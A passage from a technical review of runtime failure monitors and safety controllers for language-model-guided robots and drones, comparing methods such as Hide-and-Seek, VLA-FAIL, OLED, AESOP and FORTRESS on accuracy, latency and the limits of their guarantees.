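The distance-based monitor does little better than guessing when OpenVLA attempts new tasks, presumably because everything about a new task is far from its records. Hide-and-Seek does better on them, and on a real robot arm it scored between 91% and 97%. A vision-language model that monitored the OpenVLA runs scored 71% and took 2.3 seconds per check, compared with 84% and 0.001 seconds for Hide-and-Seek.

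If the monitor raises a false alarm in 20% of successful runs, a score of 83.4% would mean that it catches about 87% of failures. OpenVLA failed in about half of its runs, so roughly four alarms in five would be correct. If the same monitor were used on a robot that fails only once in 50 runs, about one alarm in 12 would be correct.

Hide-and-Seek learns from recorded failures, which may be expensive or dangerous to collect. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) instead combines two checks that need only normal data. One measures how far the policy's internal activity is from its training data. The other compares overlapping plans, using one plan per step instead of many samples. Together they add 1 to 3 milliseconds to each prediction.

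Seligmann and colleagues measured how well each monitor ranked failed runs above successful ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. In simulation, VLA-FAIL averaged 0.94 with a policy called X-VLA and 0.72 with π₀.₅. STAC scored 1.00 with X-VLA but raised its alarms later than VLA-FAIL did. It scored only 0.45 with π₀.₅. A monitor's result with one policy is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform with another. VLA-FAIL can also miss failures in which the robot acts consistently, such as when it confidently stops or ignores its instruction.

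*OLED* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write the rules for a monitor. Before a new task, the model adapts general rules to the instruction and the first camera image. Each rule specifies when it applies, what would violate it and what the monitor should excuse. For example, one rule applies while the robot is carrying an object. The object falling before its intended release violates the rule, but setting it down on the way is allowed. A second model then checks the rules against the video.

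On four sets of recordings, OLED's balanced accuracy was 3.1 to 10.3 percentage points higher than that of ViFailback-8B, a vision-language model. Timing also matters, because a robot can recover less if the alarm comes late, for example after a pen has rolled off the table. On one of the four sets, OLED located the start of the problem to within 25 video frames in 39% of cases, up from 24%.

### Does generated behaviour count as prepared software?

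Engineers wrote AESOP's fallbacks in advance, as ordinary software. The new part is that a language model links an event to a fallback during the flight. If the designers never thought of burning debris on a landing pad, the debris is still an unknown unknown by Beggs and Tucker's definition, but it is a known unknown by Dusparic and Cardozo's, because the system can reason about it.

FORTRESS is harder to classify. When Ganai and colleagues asked a language model for 50 dangers that a drone might meet in a city, its list included insect swarms, nearby cranes and riots. The drone might then have a threshold for insect swarms even though none of its designers had thought of them. It would have software for an event that nobody had expected, which is one of the two combinations that Beggs and Tucker left unnamed.

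FORTRESS also works out a new landing place and path during the flight, but Ganai and colleagues still write the strategy by hand, telling the drone to look for a flat roof. People similarly decided what would count as success for the six-legged robot that learned to walk after damage. FORTRESS composes a new manoeuvre from prepared parts, which is more than choosing from a list but less than inventing a new kind of response.

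A language model could go further and write new recovery code. Models already write control programs for robots, but Sinha and colleagues noted in 2024 that such methods worked offline or where response time hardly mattered. In Sun and colleagues' Code-as-Monitor system, a model generates code that checks the robot's work but does not control its recovery.

If a robot wrote its own recovery code, "no software exists" would be true when the event began but false a few seconds later. An engineer could no longer apply Beggs and Tucker's definition by reading the code before release. The engineer could examine only the program that writes the recovery code and the limits on what that code may do.

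### Wrong answers and late answers

One objection to all these systems is that they consult the language model about the cases in which learned software is least reliable. Sinha and colleagues reply that an event can be new to the robot without being new to the language model. A delivery drone may have no recordings of a burning roof, but the model's training text contains many descriptions of fires. GPT-4's 89% on dangerous anomalies supports this, although people wrote those scenes, so they contain only anomalies that somebody could imagine.

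The reply also depends on the language model receiving a correct description. In the simulated drives, the detector that embedded object lists classified 94% of scenes correctly when Sinha and colleagues corrected the lists by hand. With the object detector's own lists, the best result was 70%. AESOP's second step relies on the same kind of description, so an object missing from the list can make both steps fail, as a shared error did with Ariane's two navigation units.

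A late answer can be as harmful as a wrong one. A car travelling at 30 metres a second covers 93 metres in the 3.1 seconds that GPT-3.5 took to answer on average, and more than half a kilometre in the 19 seconds that GPT-4 took. AESOP slows the drone and keeps several courses of action available while it waits, and FORTRESS consults the models early. Neither method helps much if the danger is already closer than the stopping distance.

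AESOP's proof also depends on the limit K, which Sinha and colleagues set so that 95% of test queries would finish in time. If delays are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 alarms gets a late answer is 64%. None of the answers in their flights was late, but a drone that loses its internet connection gets no answer. Engineers could choose a default landing area in advance for this case. The paths to all the remaining areas are still open when the time runs out, so the drone could take the default path. Sinha and colleagues leave such a rule to future work.

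### Limiting what the model can command

Engineers cannot certify a newly composed manoeuvre by testing it in advance, but they can place a simple, verified controller between the language model and the motors. Before each command takes effect, this controller calculates every position the machine could reach and checks that it could still stop safely from each one. If it could not, the controller rejects the command and takes over. Hodge and colleagues describe such a design, in which a reachability check triggers a switch from a learned controller to a safety controller.

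For example, suppose the yard vehicle checks its commands every half second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. At 2 metres a second, it travels 1 metre in the half second and another 2² ÷ (2 × 2) = 1 metre while braking, so the controller allows a command to continue at that speed only if at least 2 metres ahead are clear. If the language model outputs a command for 3 metres a second, the controller can treat the vehicle as already moving at that speed and require 1.5 + 2.25 = 3.75 metres. The engineers can verify this rule without knowing why the model might command a higher speed.

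The guarantee covers only what the controller measures. In AESOP, a landing area counts as safe if the drone can stay there without exceeding its physical limits, and a drone on a burning roof meets that condition. A rule about speed and distance would probably also have allowed Cruise's taxi to pull over at under 8 miles an hour, because the software had the pedestrian's position wrong.

Even the physical limits depend on an accurate model of the machine. Sinha and colleagues' drone jumped slightly upwards as it was landing on the blue box. Their planner did not account for the extra lift a drone gets close to a surface, and the position-tracking system had a blind spot there.

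FORTRESS tries to extend the limits to dangers such as fire and frightened people by turning them into areas the planner must avoid. Ganai and colleagues prove that, under stated conditions, the drone will follow its planned path closely enough to stay out of those areas. The proof does not show that the areas are in the right places. Their placement depends on object detectors and an embedding test that missed 18% of the unsafe scenes around the four-legged robot.

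*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robot manipulation, separates formal guarantees from statistical and empirical evidence. AESOP's proof about motion is a formal guarantee. The limit on Hide-and-Seek's false alarms is statistical and holds only if new runs resemble the earlier ones. FORTRESS's success rate of over 90% is empirical. None of the three guarantees that a language model will choose the right response.

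Kim and colleagues find that formal support is weak for long tasks involving physical contact, and that methods for intervening when a robot is uncertain are still immature. A controller can keep a drone two metres from every obstacle, but a robot arm has to touch things to do its job. Stopping is not always safe either. If the arm is helping someone out of a chair when the monitor raises an alarm, freezing may leave the person half standing, and letting go may make them fall.
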